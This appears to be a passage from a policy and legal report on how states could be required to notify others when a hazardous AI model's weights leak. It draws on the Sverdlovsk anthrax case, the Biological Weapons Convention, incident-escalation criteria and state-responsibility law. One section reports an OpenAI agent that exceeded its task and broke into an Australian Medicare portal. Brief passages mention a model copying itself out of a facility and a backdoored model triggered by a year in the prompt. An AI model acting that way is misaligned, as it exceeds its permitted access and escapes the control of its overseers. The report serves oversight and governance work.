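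Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat. This seemed reasonable, since anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock and animals south of the city had died of it. The United States did not believe it. In March 1980 it asked Moscow for an explanation and publicly raised the suspicion that the outbreak had come from a biological weapons facility. Moscow repeated its original account. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented their case to scientists in the United States, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, found it plausible.

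In May 1992, Russian President Boris Yeltsin, who had led the Communist Party in the Sverdlovsk region at the time of the outbreak, admitted to a newspaper that the military had caused it. The general who headed Yeltsin's own committee on chemical and biological weapons continued to express doubt.

Meselson took a team of scientists to the city in June 1992, and they returned in August 1993. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had preserved tissue from the 1979 autopsies. The tissue showed severe chest damage, which pointed to inhaled spores. To work out where each victim had been when the spores escaped, the team interviewed victims' relatives and collected documents that the authorities had failed to confiscate.

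*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military site to the city's southern edge. Livestock had died farther south along the same line. Weather records showed the wind had blown from the north, parallel to the zone, shortly before the outbreak. According to Infection Control Today, people died as far as three miles downwind and animals more than 25 miles away. Contaminated meat would have made people ill wherever they bought or ate it, and there is no reason to expect those places to lie downwind of the site.

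The Soviet government had a strong reason to hide the leak. The Convention allowed it to keep some anthrax for vaccine research, and a few milligrams could have escaped from a lawful laboratory. But if it had admitted that the spores came from Compound 19, other governments would have asked how much anthrax the site produced and why. An honest answer would have shown that the Soviet Union was violating the Convention. The leak was therefore evidence of a prohibited programme, although it did not prove on its own that one existed.

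Habitual secrecy is also part of the explanation. The Soviet government at first said nothing about Chernobyl either, although the power station broke no treaty. But it announced that accident within three days, whereas the official story about the meat lasted until after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The difference is most likely because the government needed to protect a prohibited programme.

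### What a suspicious state can do

A state that suspects a leak from another member's laboratory can raise it under Article V of the Convention, which requires members to consult one another about any problem in applying the treaty. They can do this privately, as the United States did over Sverdlovsk, or ask for a formal meeting of all the members. Cuba requested the first of two such meetings in 1997, after accusing the United States of dropping crop-eating insects from an aircraft. Russia requested the second in 2022, over American support for laboratories in Ukraine. Members did not agree on a conclusion about the accusation at either meeting.

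Article VI lets a state complain to the UN Security Council and ask it to investigate. Russia made the only such complaint, in October 2022, again over the laboratories in Ukraine. Russia and China voted for the proposed investigation, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. Any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation, so the Soviet Union could have blocked one into Sverdlovsk.

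Under Article VII, members must help a state that asks for assistance if the Security Council decides that a violation of the Convention has endangered that state. No state appears to have invoked this article. It would not help the victims of an accidental leak from a lawful laboratory, because such a leak need not involve a violation. Article V is the only one of these provisions that a state can use without alleging a violation.

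### The talks of 2025 and 2026

Members spent several years negotiating a binding agreement to strengthen the Convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001. In 2022 they set up a working group to try again. The group's seven topics include transparency, compliance and verification. It works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

The process nearly stalled in December 2025. At their annual meeting, members could not agree on a programme of work or even rules of procedure, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025), and the meeting ended on the first of its three planned days. The dispute was over a Russian position. About a dozen delegations spoke, and none explicitly supported that position, according to CBW Events (2025).

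By the end of its August 2026 session, the working group had provisionally agreed the whole section on confidence-building measures and most of what remained on verification. The support unit calculated that 93.5 per cent of the draft had formal or informal agreement, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). This figure overstates how close the members are to a system of inspections, because some of the verification text only lists what future discussions might cover. During the session, the United States raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding", and Russia pressed the others to consider its proposal that states declare their military laboratories abroad (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026).

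Members are not committed to the individual paragraphs they agree on until they accept the whole text. The working group has one session left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, and is due to report to a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding" without agreement.

### A baseline for judging a leak

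Yearly reports are too slow to serve as a warning, and they do not stop a government from lying. Russia's delegate told the August 2025 talks that his country had taken part every year since 1987, but the Soviet Union was still running its biological weapons programme for the first few of those years. Russia acknowledged the programme in the past-activities form of its 1992 report, which the United States considered incomplete.

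A yearly report is useful because the government has to describe its laboratories before it knows that anything will go wrong. If a microbe escapes from a laboratory and the host state had already declared both the laboratory and its work on that type of microbe, it can admit the leak without revealing a secret programme, and other governments have less reason to suspect one. If the laboratory was missing from the report, the host state must explain the omission as well as the leak. An urgent notice written after the leak can't provide this check, because by then the government knows what it needs to explain.

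An agreement on hazardous research models would need more detailed records than the Convention's forms provide. States declare laboratories and types of microbe, but not individual samples. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* shows that scientists can still read the genome of the bacteria that killed the victims. But to link such a genome to a particular laboratory, they need that laboratory's strains for comparison, and the yearly reports do not supply them. Similarly, a list of permitted facilities would not show whether a leaked model was ever declared. The list would have to include each model, perhaps with a hash of its weights so that an investigator could recognise an unaltered copy.

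A yearly deadline would also be too slow for models. Under the Convention's timetable, a laboratory that opened on 1 January 2025 would first have to appear in the report due on 15 April 2026, more than fifteen months later. This delay matters little for a building that takes years to construct, but researchers can fine-tune a small model in an afternoon. If that model leaked the following week, no one could tell from its absence from the latest list whether the host state had been honest. States would have to register each hazardous model by the time it was made, and could use the yearly report to confirm that the register was complete.

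In the invented case, State C could then check whether State A had registered the institute's hacking model before the attack on C's hospitals. If A had registered it, C would have less reason to suspect a secret weapons project and could concentrate on how well A and B had guarded the file. Someone in A's government could still have leaked it on purpose. If A had not registered the model, C would have evidence of a violation even without knowing who uploaded the copy.

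A full list of hazardous models would also show thieves where to look. Restricting it to governments, as most states do with their reports under the Convention, would still expose it to every member's intelligence services. It would be safer for a central body to hold the detailed entries under seal and open one only when a leaked file had to be identified.

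## What a duty to notify a leaked model could say

A central body could use a sealed register to identify a leaked model, but someone would first have to report the leak. No treaty requires a state to do so. A notification clause would have to specify what triggers the duty, which state must give notice and to whom, how soon, and what it must disclose.

### What sets off the duty

The duty could begin when a leaked model has hurt someone, when somebody confirms that a copy exists, or when there is good reason to suspect one. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues against waiting for harm. A developer may notice that someone has taken its weights, but any injuries happen later, in places the developer can't observe. Under a rule that requires confirmed harm, as California's generally does for stolen weights, the report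 would therefore come too late.

Their paper proposes eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor applies them in order and reaches one of three results: "escalate", which mobilises other governments; "alert", which informs them or offers help; or "discard".

1. Was AI a causal factor? If it clearly was not, the assessor discards the incident.
2. Is the system in scope? The paper proposes no exclusions, even for military use.
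3. Has an immediate trigger occurred? Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of dangerous weights, and a developer's inability to stop its own system each lead straight to escalation.
4. Is the incident part of a pattern? The assessor combines incidents that share a cause and fall within 30 to 90 days of each other, depending on the type of cause.
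5. Has harm occurred, and is it "severe" or "catastrophic", the top two levels of a five-level scale? If so, the assessor escalates.
6. Does stopping or responding to the spread of harm across borders require international coordination?
7. Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others?
8. Did a near miss reveal a weakness that other developers or countries may share? If so, the assessor sends an alert.

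Gomez and colleagues chose the criteria from a list of 27 candidates. They rejected the culprit's intent as a criterion, partly because assessors rarely know it early on. The same reasoning applies to a leak, because the host state may never learn who copied the model.

*When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, by Gomez and Machado, applies its criteria to ten documented incidents and to variants with some of the facts changed. Under these criteria, five of the ten incidents led to escalation, including a Chinese-linked group's use of Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage. Two led to alerts and three to no action. None involved the theft of weights. The paper's finding about stolen weights comes mainly from comparing the criteria with the European and Californian rules. The reasoning is sound, but nobody has tested that trigger on a real leak.

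The discarded incidents included the Israeli army's reported use of AI to identify targets, which was chosen to test an exclusion for military applications. That exclusion is hard to reconcile with criteria that exclude no field. A treaty clause should state plainly whether it covers military laboratories, since some permitted facilities would probably belong to armed forces.

### The hypothetical leak under the eight criteria

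In the invented case, State A's institute learns on 1 March that its hacking model is on a public file-sharing network. The first criterion is already difficult to apply, because somebody has copied the model but it has not caused anything yet. An assessor who read the criterion literally would discard the leak before reaching the one on stolen weights. That is clearly not the intent, and a clause would avoid the problem if its only test were whether an unauthorised copy exists.

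Under the third criterion, the assessor must escalate if the model's "unmitigated capabilities" (those it has without safeguards) "pose a significant uplift in misuse risk" and nobody has confirmed containment. Nobody could confirm containment of a file that strangers are downloading, so the result depends on the uplift, which is how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do. If the model is well ahead of public ones, other governments hear about it on 1 March.

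If the model is only slightly better than public ones, the assessor moves on, finds no pattern, harm or averted disaster, and could then "discard" the leak. An assessor who treated the spread of copies as spreading harm would instead escalate the leak under the sixth criterion, because removing the copies requires action abroad. After the July attack, four months after the leak, the patients' injuries in State C would probably count as severe, and the assessor would then escalate the incident.

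A register of hazardous models would remove most of this uncertainty. When a facility registered a model, the host state and the central body would decide whether it was dangerous, so nobody would have to estimate uplift on the day of a leak.

### Suspicion or proof

A facility that finds its model online can confirm the leak at once, but a secret theft leaves only indirect signs. If the facility waits for proof, it may not notify anyone until the model has been used in an attack. A duty to notify on reasonable suspicion would give earlier warning. To limit false alarms, drafters could list the signs that trigger the duty, as the American pathogen rules do. These would include an unexplained outgoing transfer as large as the weights file and a credible offer to sell the model.

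Gomez and colleagues' treatment of irreversible harm supports the earlier trigger. They use D for the share of the damage that nobody can undo, from 0 (all reversible) to 1 (all irreversible). Total damage is roughly the cost per victim times the number of victims times D, plus the cost of reaching a new normal. Assessors rarely know D at the start, so they use the highest value that fits the first report and revise it as they learn more. The earlier trigger avoids losing time that a government can't recover, and the government can still withdraw a warning that proves unnecessary.

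The paper also sets D at 1 for all later stages of recovery if the responsible party can't regain control of the system. This would apply to weights on a public network. For a lost laptop, D might start at 1 and fall almost to 0 when somebody finds the machine with its encrypted drive untouched. The host state could report both leaks on the first day and correct the laptop report later.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

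The closest thing to an international notification arrangement for AI is a channel that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create in September 2026. The White House called it a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. China's foreign ministry described the agreement similarly but used the term AI.

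In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let each country promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), an article by the Azerbaijani news agency Report based on the official text. He also said the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

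The channel was not yet working in mid-November. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the two governments still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Neither government appears to have published a list of triggers or contact points. An investor AFP interviewed for The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the text defined an incident, and gave a stolen model as his first example.

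Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but the meeting produced no major breakthrough. Bessent later said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The leaders were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

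Even without a binding duty, a government has a reason to use such a channel after a leak. Suppose criminals attack Chinese hospitals with a stolen American model. Chinese investigators who recognised the model might suspect the American government, and a denial after the attack would do little to convince them otherwise. A notice sent months earlier would be better evidence that the model had left American control.

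The two governments may not have the information to send. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in a Slovenian newspaper, argues that leading AI companies in both countries do not currently give their governments the information the channel would need. It points out that the White House accord that six American companies signed in September does not require them to inform regulators or set deadlines. An international clause would therefore have to make each host state require reports from its own facilities.

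Drafters could extend the MIRI draft's article on reporting "inadvertent discoveries" to leaked weights, but the article covers only reporting within a country.

### Which state should notify, and whom

Under Bessent's formula, the state whose model leaked would give the notice. In the invented case this is State A, even if the copy came from the university in State B. The duty could instead fall on the state where the copying happened, but nobody knows where that was, so A and B could each claim that the duty belonged to the other.

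A safer rule would require any party that learns of a leak to give notice, and make the host state responsible for the full details, because it has the facility's records. Duplicate notices would cause little trouble. A party that merely finds the file, as C might, could send a brief notice and leave the details to A.

Since A cannot know in advance which states are at risk, it should notify a central technical body, which would warn all the parties. This would also prevent A from giving its allies details and everyone else only a vague warning. The drawback is that information about the leak could also escape from the central body.

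### The Medicare portal and the cost of a late notice

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance. The model's weights stayed with OpenAI, so this was an agent escape, not a leak. The case is still useful for judging a notification rule because the company had to tell a foreign government what had happened, and no treaty set out how.

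Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents that the Australian government released in November. OpenAI had asked the agent, which ran without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. It then got into the Medicare portal early on 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

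OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after it learned of the incident. It attributed this gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The company later said it had wanted to give a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

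The email usefully described what the model had done and what OpenAI had found no evidence of, and it offered a briefing. But it went to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, more than five days after the email arrived. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September.

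A notification deadline that started at discovery would have saved about four weeks. Only a duty to check logs could have shortened the time before OpenAI noticed the break-in. Australia was responsible for the delay of a week and a half after the email arrived, which shows why each government needs a contact point that someone watches at all hours. The recipient should also have to acknowledge the notice, so that the sender knows to telephone if no answer comes.

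### Deadlines

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues sets a deadline for answering another party's concerns, but not for warning other parties about a leak. If one party raises a concern about another's compliance, the second party would have to reply within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If C noticed the file and asked A about it at noon on 1 March, A would have to reply by the end of 2 March and explain by 6 March. This would help with a leak that outsiders can see, but not with a secret theft, because nobody outside A would know to ask.

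A host state could realistically send the warning within 24 hours of reasonable suspicion if the notice is allowed to be incomplete. The period should start when the facility or an approved recipient first has grounds to suspect a leak. If it started only when the government found out, a facility could delay the notice indefinitely by keeping quiet.

### What the notice should contain

The first notice can be short. It should identify the model in the register, explain how the leak was discovered, state whether strangers can download the copy, and list what the facility has done so far. It should also name an official who can answer questions at any hour. The host state could write "not yet known" for everything else.

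Later messages should help other countries protect themselves, as the wind and weather details in a nuclear notice do. For a hacking model, the most useful information is the list of software weaknesses it exploited in the facility's tests. The companies that make the software could fix these weaknesses before anyone used the model. The list would also help attackers, so A should send each entry only to the company concerned and, once the fixes are ready, tell other governments which products to update.

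The notice would need different details for other models. For a deceptive model like those in Hubinger et al., it should give the year that, when it appears in the prompt, makes the model write flawed code. People who had downloaded the model under another name could then test for the hidden behaviour. For a model tuned on biology, governments would want to know which steps of dangerous work it makes easier, so they could warn suppliers of the materials those steps require.

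The host state should report important new facts within a day, send weekly updates during the first month, and then give a full account. Since nobody can prove that every copy has been deleted, the central body could end the duty once public models are as capable as the leaked one.

### Whether a notice helps people find the file

The main objection to a duty to notify is that a warning reveals that there is a leaked model to find. A thief may have one copy on one drive, and an announcement could start a search for it among criminals and foreign intelligence services. The objection is especially serious between rivals. Trump said in September that he would "rather not integrate" with China on AI because the United States was at least a year ahead, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. A president with that view would be reluctant to tell Beijing that a leading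 American model had leaked.

Drafters could answer much of this by requiring a confidential notice first and a public one later. The host state would tell the central body everything, including where the file was. The body would warn the other governments without giving the location, the file name or the hash. It could give the hash privately to companies that host models, so they could block exact copies.

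Confidential notification works best when few people know about the copy. If the file is already on a public network, secrecy achieves little, and a public notice should follow at once, without a link to the file.

A confidential warning to every party would still reach some governments that wanted the model, and even a few lines might prompt their intelligence services to search for it. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China would lead the coalition together, so neither could expect to keep much from the other. But a government can't tell its hospitals to prepare for a danger it hasn't heard of, and an intelligence service able to steal the model may well be able to learn of the leak without a notice.

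The central body should decide how long the secrecy lasts, subject to a fixed limit. The host state should not decide, because it also has its reputation to protect. The country that suffered the incident may have the same motive. In the Medicare case, three days after the portal went offline, an Australian official planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement.

### A model clause

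A clause that followed these choices might read as follows. The periods are suggestions.

1. A party shall notify the technical body when there are reasonable grounds to suspect that an unauthorised copy of a hazardous research model exists outside a permitted facility's control. The duty applies whether or not anyone has suffered harm, and whether or not the party had registered the model.
2. The host state owes this notice. Any other party that learns of a copy also owes it, including a party whose institution held the model as an approved recipient.
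3. The notice is due within 24 hours of the time when the facility, the recipient or the government first had those grounds, whichever was earliest.
4. The notice shall identify the model, the grounds for suspicion, the known location and availability of the copy, the measures taken and a contact who is available at all hours. A party shall not delay the notice because some of this information is missing.
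5. The technical body shall acknowledge the notice within an hour. Within 24 hours it shall warn all parties, omitting anything that would help a reader find the file.
6. The host state shall report important new facts within 24 hours, send weekly updates for the first month and give a full account after 30 days. It shall then report monthly until the technical body ends the duty.
7. The technical body shall inform the public at once if the public can already download the copy, and otherwise within 14 days.
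8. A party that receives a question about a suspected leak shall reply within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days.
9. Each party shall require its permitted facilities, including military ones, to check for leaks and report them to the government immediately.

The fourteen-day limit is the most debatable of these numbers, because a facility searching for a single stolen drive might need longer. Drafters could let the technical body extend the period once. The first paragraph covers unregistered models because a state could otherwise avoid the duty by breaking the registration rule.

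### The hypothetical leak, day by day

Under this clause, State C would have four months to prepare for the attack. That might not be enough, since hospitals often install security fixes slowly and the attackers might use a weakness that the institute's tests had missed. The clause would also ensure that A and B preserved their records while the evidence was fresh, though it would not reveal who uploaded the file.

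| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March, morning | The institute finds its model on the file-sharing network. The hash matches the version it sent to the university in B, and the institute tells A's government. |
| 1 March, evening | A notifies the technical body, which acknowledges the notice within an hour. A writes "not yet known" for the cause. |
| 2 March | The technical body checks the hash against its sealed register and warns all parties. Because the file is already public, it also publishes a short notice without a link. B orders the university to preserve its logs. |
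| 3 March | B sends its own notice, stating that it doesn't yet know whether the copy came from the university. |
| 8 March | A sends its first weekly update. The institute has told the software companies concerned about the weaknesses that the model exploited in tests. |
| 31 March | A gives its full account. Neither A nor B can show who uploaded the file. |
| April to June | A reports monthly. Software companies release fixes, and C's government tells hospitals to install them. |
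| 1 July | Attackers disrupt hospital computers in C, and patients suffer harm. C sees similarities to the model in A's reports and asks A about them. |
| By 3 July | A replies to C within the 36-hour limit. |
| 6 July | A provides clarification, including test records that C's investigators can compare with the traces of the attack. |
| 10 July | The investigators confirm that the attackers used the leaked model, and the institute learns of this. |
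| 11 July | A reports the finding to the technical body, which warns the other parties that attackers are using the model. |

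## When existing law makes a leak the state's breach

Prompt notice would give State C time to protect its hospitals, but it would not settle whether State A or State B had broken an obligation by letting the model leak. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, C would have to show that conduct attributable to A or B breached that state's international obligations, though the conduct can be a failure to act. According to the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), states have faced claims over omissions at least as often as over actions.

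The Articles are not a treaty, but international courts apply many of them as customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow in practice and accept as binding. State A therefore couldn't escape those Articles by arguing that it never signed them. It could agree on different rules with the other parties to an AI treaty, and those rules would take priority among them. In 2001 the Commission suggested that governments might later turn the Articles into a treaty, but the UN General Assembly has put off the decision ever since. In December 2025 it moved the question to its 83rd session, which begins in 2028, according to the International Law Commission's *State responsibility*.

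### Whose conduct counts as the state's

The simplest case is a laboratory that is part of the government. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ, from a national ministry to a local council, is attributed to the state. If the facility belonged to A's defence ministry, whatever its staff did in their official capacity would be A's conduct. A could not avoid this by registering the laboratory as a separate legal body while still running it as part of the government.

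The International Law Commission usually treats a state-owned company as separate from the state, even if the state founded it by a special law. The company's conduct counts as the state's if the company is exercising public powers, or if the state uses its ownership to bring about a particular result. A leak from a state-owned AI developer would therefore not automatically be the state's act. Whether a leak from a public university was the state's act would depend on how closely the government ran the university.

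Article 7 deals with officials who disobey orders. In the Caire case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French citizen, failed, took him to a barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their rank and used means it gave them. By the same reasoning, if an employee of a state laboratory used official access to copy and sell the weights, C could attribute the theft to A even though A had forbidden it. A would answer that selling secrets is a purely private act, which the Articles exclude. The test is whether the official acted with apparent authority, which is hard to apply to a secret theft because the thief doesn't deal with anyone who could be misled by his position.

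A model that copied itself out of the facility would raise a question the drafters did not face. Under the commentary, an act of a state must involve an action or omission by a human being or a group. C would therefore have to base its claim on what the people running the model did or failed to do, such as giving it access to its own weights or ignoring an alarm.

Article 5 covers private bodies that the law has empowered to exercise governmental authority. The International Law Commission gives the examples of a security firm that guards prisoners and an airline with delegated powers over immigration. Only the use of those powers is attributed to the state, so if a railway company has its own police, an arrest is the state's act but the sale of a ticket is not. A private institute that studies AI models exercises no such power. A private auditor that inspects permitted facilities on the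 government's behalf, and can suspend their licences, probably does, so the state would be responsible for the auditor's mistakes in those inspections.

A state is also responsible for the acts of private people who follow its instructions or act under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) applied a strict version of this rule in a 1986 case about American support for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held the United States responsible for its own support but not for all the contras' abuses, because there was no proof that it had effective control of the operations in which they were committed. A UN criminal tribunal later preferred a looser test of "overall control", but in 2007 the ICJ declined to adopt it for state responsibility. Under the strict test, a research grant from A would not make A responsible for the institute's mistakes.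 But if A's intelligence service told the institute to pass the model to a friendly militia, the transfer would be A's act.

A licence falls well short of this, because the commentary on Article 5 excludes activities that a state merely permits as part of its general regulation of society. A does not run the institute, but its own conduct includes its decision to grant the licence, its inspections and its response to any warning signs. The commentary gives the example of a crowd seizing an embassy. The seizure is not the host government's act, but the government is responsible if it failed to take the necessary steps to protect the building. C would therefore direct its claim at A's supervision of the institute.

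A state can make private conduct its own by acknowledging and adopting it, as Iran did when its leaders approved the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. Acknowledging that the conduct happened is not enough. A could therefore report the leak, and even express regret, without adopting the institute's conduct, which should reassure a government that is considering whether to send a notice.

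### When a failure to prevent becomes a breach

The law of state responsibility does not generally require C to prove that A intended harm or that damage occurred. Either matters only if the particular obligation makes it part of the test for breach. If an agreement required yearly inspections and A skipped one, A would be in breach even if no model ever leaked. A could not defend itself by arguing that its own law allowed it to skip the inspection.

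A duty to prevent an event is different, because a state breaks it only when the event occurs. The International Law Commission notes that such duties usually require states to take all reasonable or necessary measures, but not to guarantee success. If a host state was careless but nothing had leaked, it would not yet have broken this duty, though it might have broken a separate duty to inspect. If a model then leaked, the breach would be complete on the day the copy left the facility's control, even if no attack followed for months.

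Whether the breach continues after that day depends on the obligation. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, fumes from a Canadian smelter damaged land in the United States, and the breach lasted as long as the pollution did. The commentary contrasts this with a duty to keep information from being published, since publication may defeat the duty's purpose at once. Leaked weights are more like published information than fumes, so their continued circulation would be an effect of A's breach, not a continuation of it. But if A also failed to warn other states, that breach would continue until it notified them.

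### What courts have expected of a careful state

The best-known authority for the duty to warn is the Corfu Channel case. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but in 1949 the ICJ held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had warned nobody. Albanian lookouts had reported the approaching ships almost two hours before the first explosion, so there was time to warn them.

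The judgment also helps a victim when another state holds the evidence. The Court refused to presume that Albania knew of the mines simply because they were in its waters. But since Albania controlled the area, the Court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided that the evidence left no reasonable doubt. The logs that would show what happened at A's institute are in A, so C would need similar freedom. But the university in B held the same version of the file, and evidence that points equally to both places would not meet the Court's standard.

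In the Bosnian genocide case, decided in 2007, the ICJ considered how hard a state must try to prevent genocide. Bosnian Serb forces had murdered more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995. Serbia had financed and supplied those forces, but the Court did not attribute the massacre to it. The Court found instead that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide, because it had influence over the killers, should have been aware of a serious risk, and did nothing to stop them. Although this was a duty of conduct, Serbia could breach it only if genocide occurred.

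The Court added that a state cannot defend itself by showing that its best efforts would have failed anyway. If this reasoning applied to a leak, A could not excuse lax security by arguing that a foreign intelligence service would have got in regardless. But the Court confined its analysis to the Genocide Convention, and a tribunal might well hesitate to extend it from genocide to the theft of a model.

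A state can guard properly against a danger and still break its duties to other states. A treaty required Uruguay to inform a joint river commission before authorising two pulp mills on a river it shares with Argentina, but it did not do so in time. One of the mills began operating in 2007. In 2010 the ICJ found that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform and negotiate. The Court did not find that Uruguay had failed to protect the river, because Argentina's evidence of harmful pollution was not convincing. Similarly, A could break a duty to register a model or report a leak even if its security was faultless.

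Under the Pulp Mills judgment, due diligence also requires a state to adopt suitable rules for private companies and show "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", which includes monitoring the companies. Where an industrial project may cause significant harm across a border, the state must ensure that someone assesses the environmental impact beforehand. A host state that licensed a hacking model without considering what a leak could do would find it hard to argue that it had exercised due diligence.

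The closest parallel to a permitted facility comes from deep-seabed mining. A private company may explore for minerals there only if a state sponsors it. Nauru, a small Pacific island state, had sponsored one and feared that it could not afford the liability if something went wrong. In 2011, at the request of the International Seabed Authority, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that a sponsor must adopt and enforce laws and administrative measures, and that a contract with the company is not enough. But the sponsor does not guarantee that the company will comply, and it is not liable merely because the company broke the rules.

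The chamber made the standard of care depend on the risk, and noted that measures adequate today may become inadequate as knowledge improves. It also held rich and poor sponsors to the same general standard, partly to stop companies from seeking out states with weak rules. AI companies could seek out lenient host states too. Under a standard that rises with knowledge, a security plan that was reasonable when A licensed the institute might no longer be reasonable after a theft from a similar facility elsewhere.

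The ICJ's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change links licences to responsibility more directly. The Court advised that states must use stringent due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state that fails to do so, for example by granting licences to explore for fossil fuels, may commit a wrongful act. The Court also advised that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private emitters, even if their emissions are not attributed to it. The same argument would apply to a government that licensed hazardous models and did not control their holders. However, advisory opinions are not binding, and this one depends on climate treaties and decades of agreed science, which have no equivalent for AI models.

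### The prevention articles and harm that is not physical

The Commission also produced the *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), which cover hazardous activities that international law does not prohibit. These would include running a permitted facility. The preamble recalls that a state's freedom to permit activities on its territory "is not unlimited". Under the articles, a state must authorise the activity in advance, assess the risk, and take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm abroad or at least reduce the risk. The articles cover both a small chance of disaster and a large chance of lesser but still significant harm.

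Article 17 requires the state of origin to notify any state likely to be affected by an emergency, without delay and by the fastest means it has, and to provide all the relevant information available. This is close to the notice that C would have wanted from A in March.

The articles, however, cover only activities that may cause harm through their "physical consequences". A virus that escapes from a laboratory fits this description because the virus itself makes people ill, whereas copied weights harm nobody until someone decides to use them. The patients in C were injured, but the institute's research led to their injuries only through the choices of an unidentified group. The difference is much like that between an explosion at an arms depot and a shooting with a rifle stolen from the depot.

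C could reply that the Commission added the limit mainly to exclude the effects of economic policy, such as one country's interest rates affecting another's jobs, rather than dangerous software. This is a fair argument about the drafters' aims, but it conflicts with the plain wording.

The prevention articles are not in force as a treaty either. The International Law Commission recommended a convention, according to the UN General Assembly's *Allocation of loss in the case of transboundary harm* (2006), but the Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* reports that none had resulted by 2015. None appears to have followed since. Some of the articles' content reflects customary law, including the duty to take care to prevent physical harm to neighbours. For a leaked model, Article 17 is more useful as a draft for a treaty clause than as a rule that A has already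 broken.

### The dispute over cyberspace

In the Corfu Channel case, the ICJ stated that states have a general duty not to knowingly let their territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights. Governments disagree about whether this duty applies to computer networks. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states "should not" knowingly allow such use of their territory, but listed this as a voluntary norm.

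France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Japan and Costa Rica have taken the position that international law already requires due diligence in cyberspace. The African Union adopted a similar position in 2024. They mainly argue that a general rule covers new technology unless states agree on an exception. On this view, nobody needs to prove a separate customary rule for computers, just as nobody needed a new rule for each new kind of mine.

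The United States, Britain, Israel and New Zealand have not accepted this duty. Britain argued in 2021 that states' description of the norm as non-binding suggested that no specific customary rule yet existed. The United States said that year that it had not found the practice and legal conviction needed to establish a general duty. Some governments also worry that such a duty would require them to monitor private networks.

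The supporters have the better reading of Corfu Channel, since the Court did not confine the principle to the sea. But the objectors include states with some of the most important AI companies and computer networks, and a tribunal would find it hard to call the rule settled without their agreement. A claim by C that relied only on cyber due diligence would therefore be uncertain, especially against one of the objectors.

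Even if the supporters are right, the duty may fall on the wrong state. It mainly concerns a government that knows, or should know, that someone is using computers on its territory to harm another country. In the invented case, that would be the government of the country from which the attackers struck the hospitals, and nobody knows which country that was. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential 2017 study of the law on cyber operations, supports a duty to stop known operations but not a general duty to take preventive measures. C's complaint against A is about prevention, since A's institute lost the model months before the attack. Cyber due diligence might require A to remove copies from servers on its own territory, but it would be a weak basis for claiming that A should have secured the file.

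### Whether the host state has an excuse

Excuses matter mainly when a state has promised a result or missed a fixed deadline. The most obvious excuse is force majeure, which covers an irresistible force or unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes compliance materially impossible.

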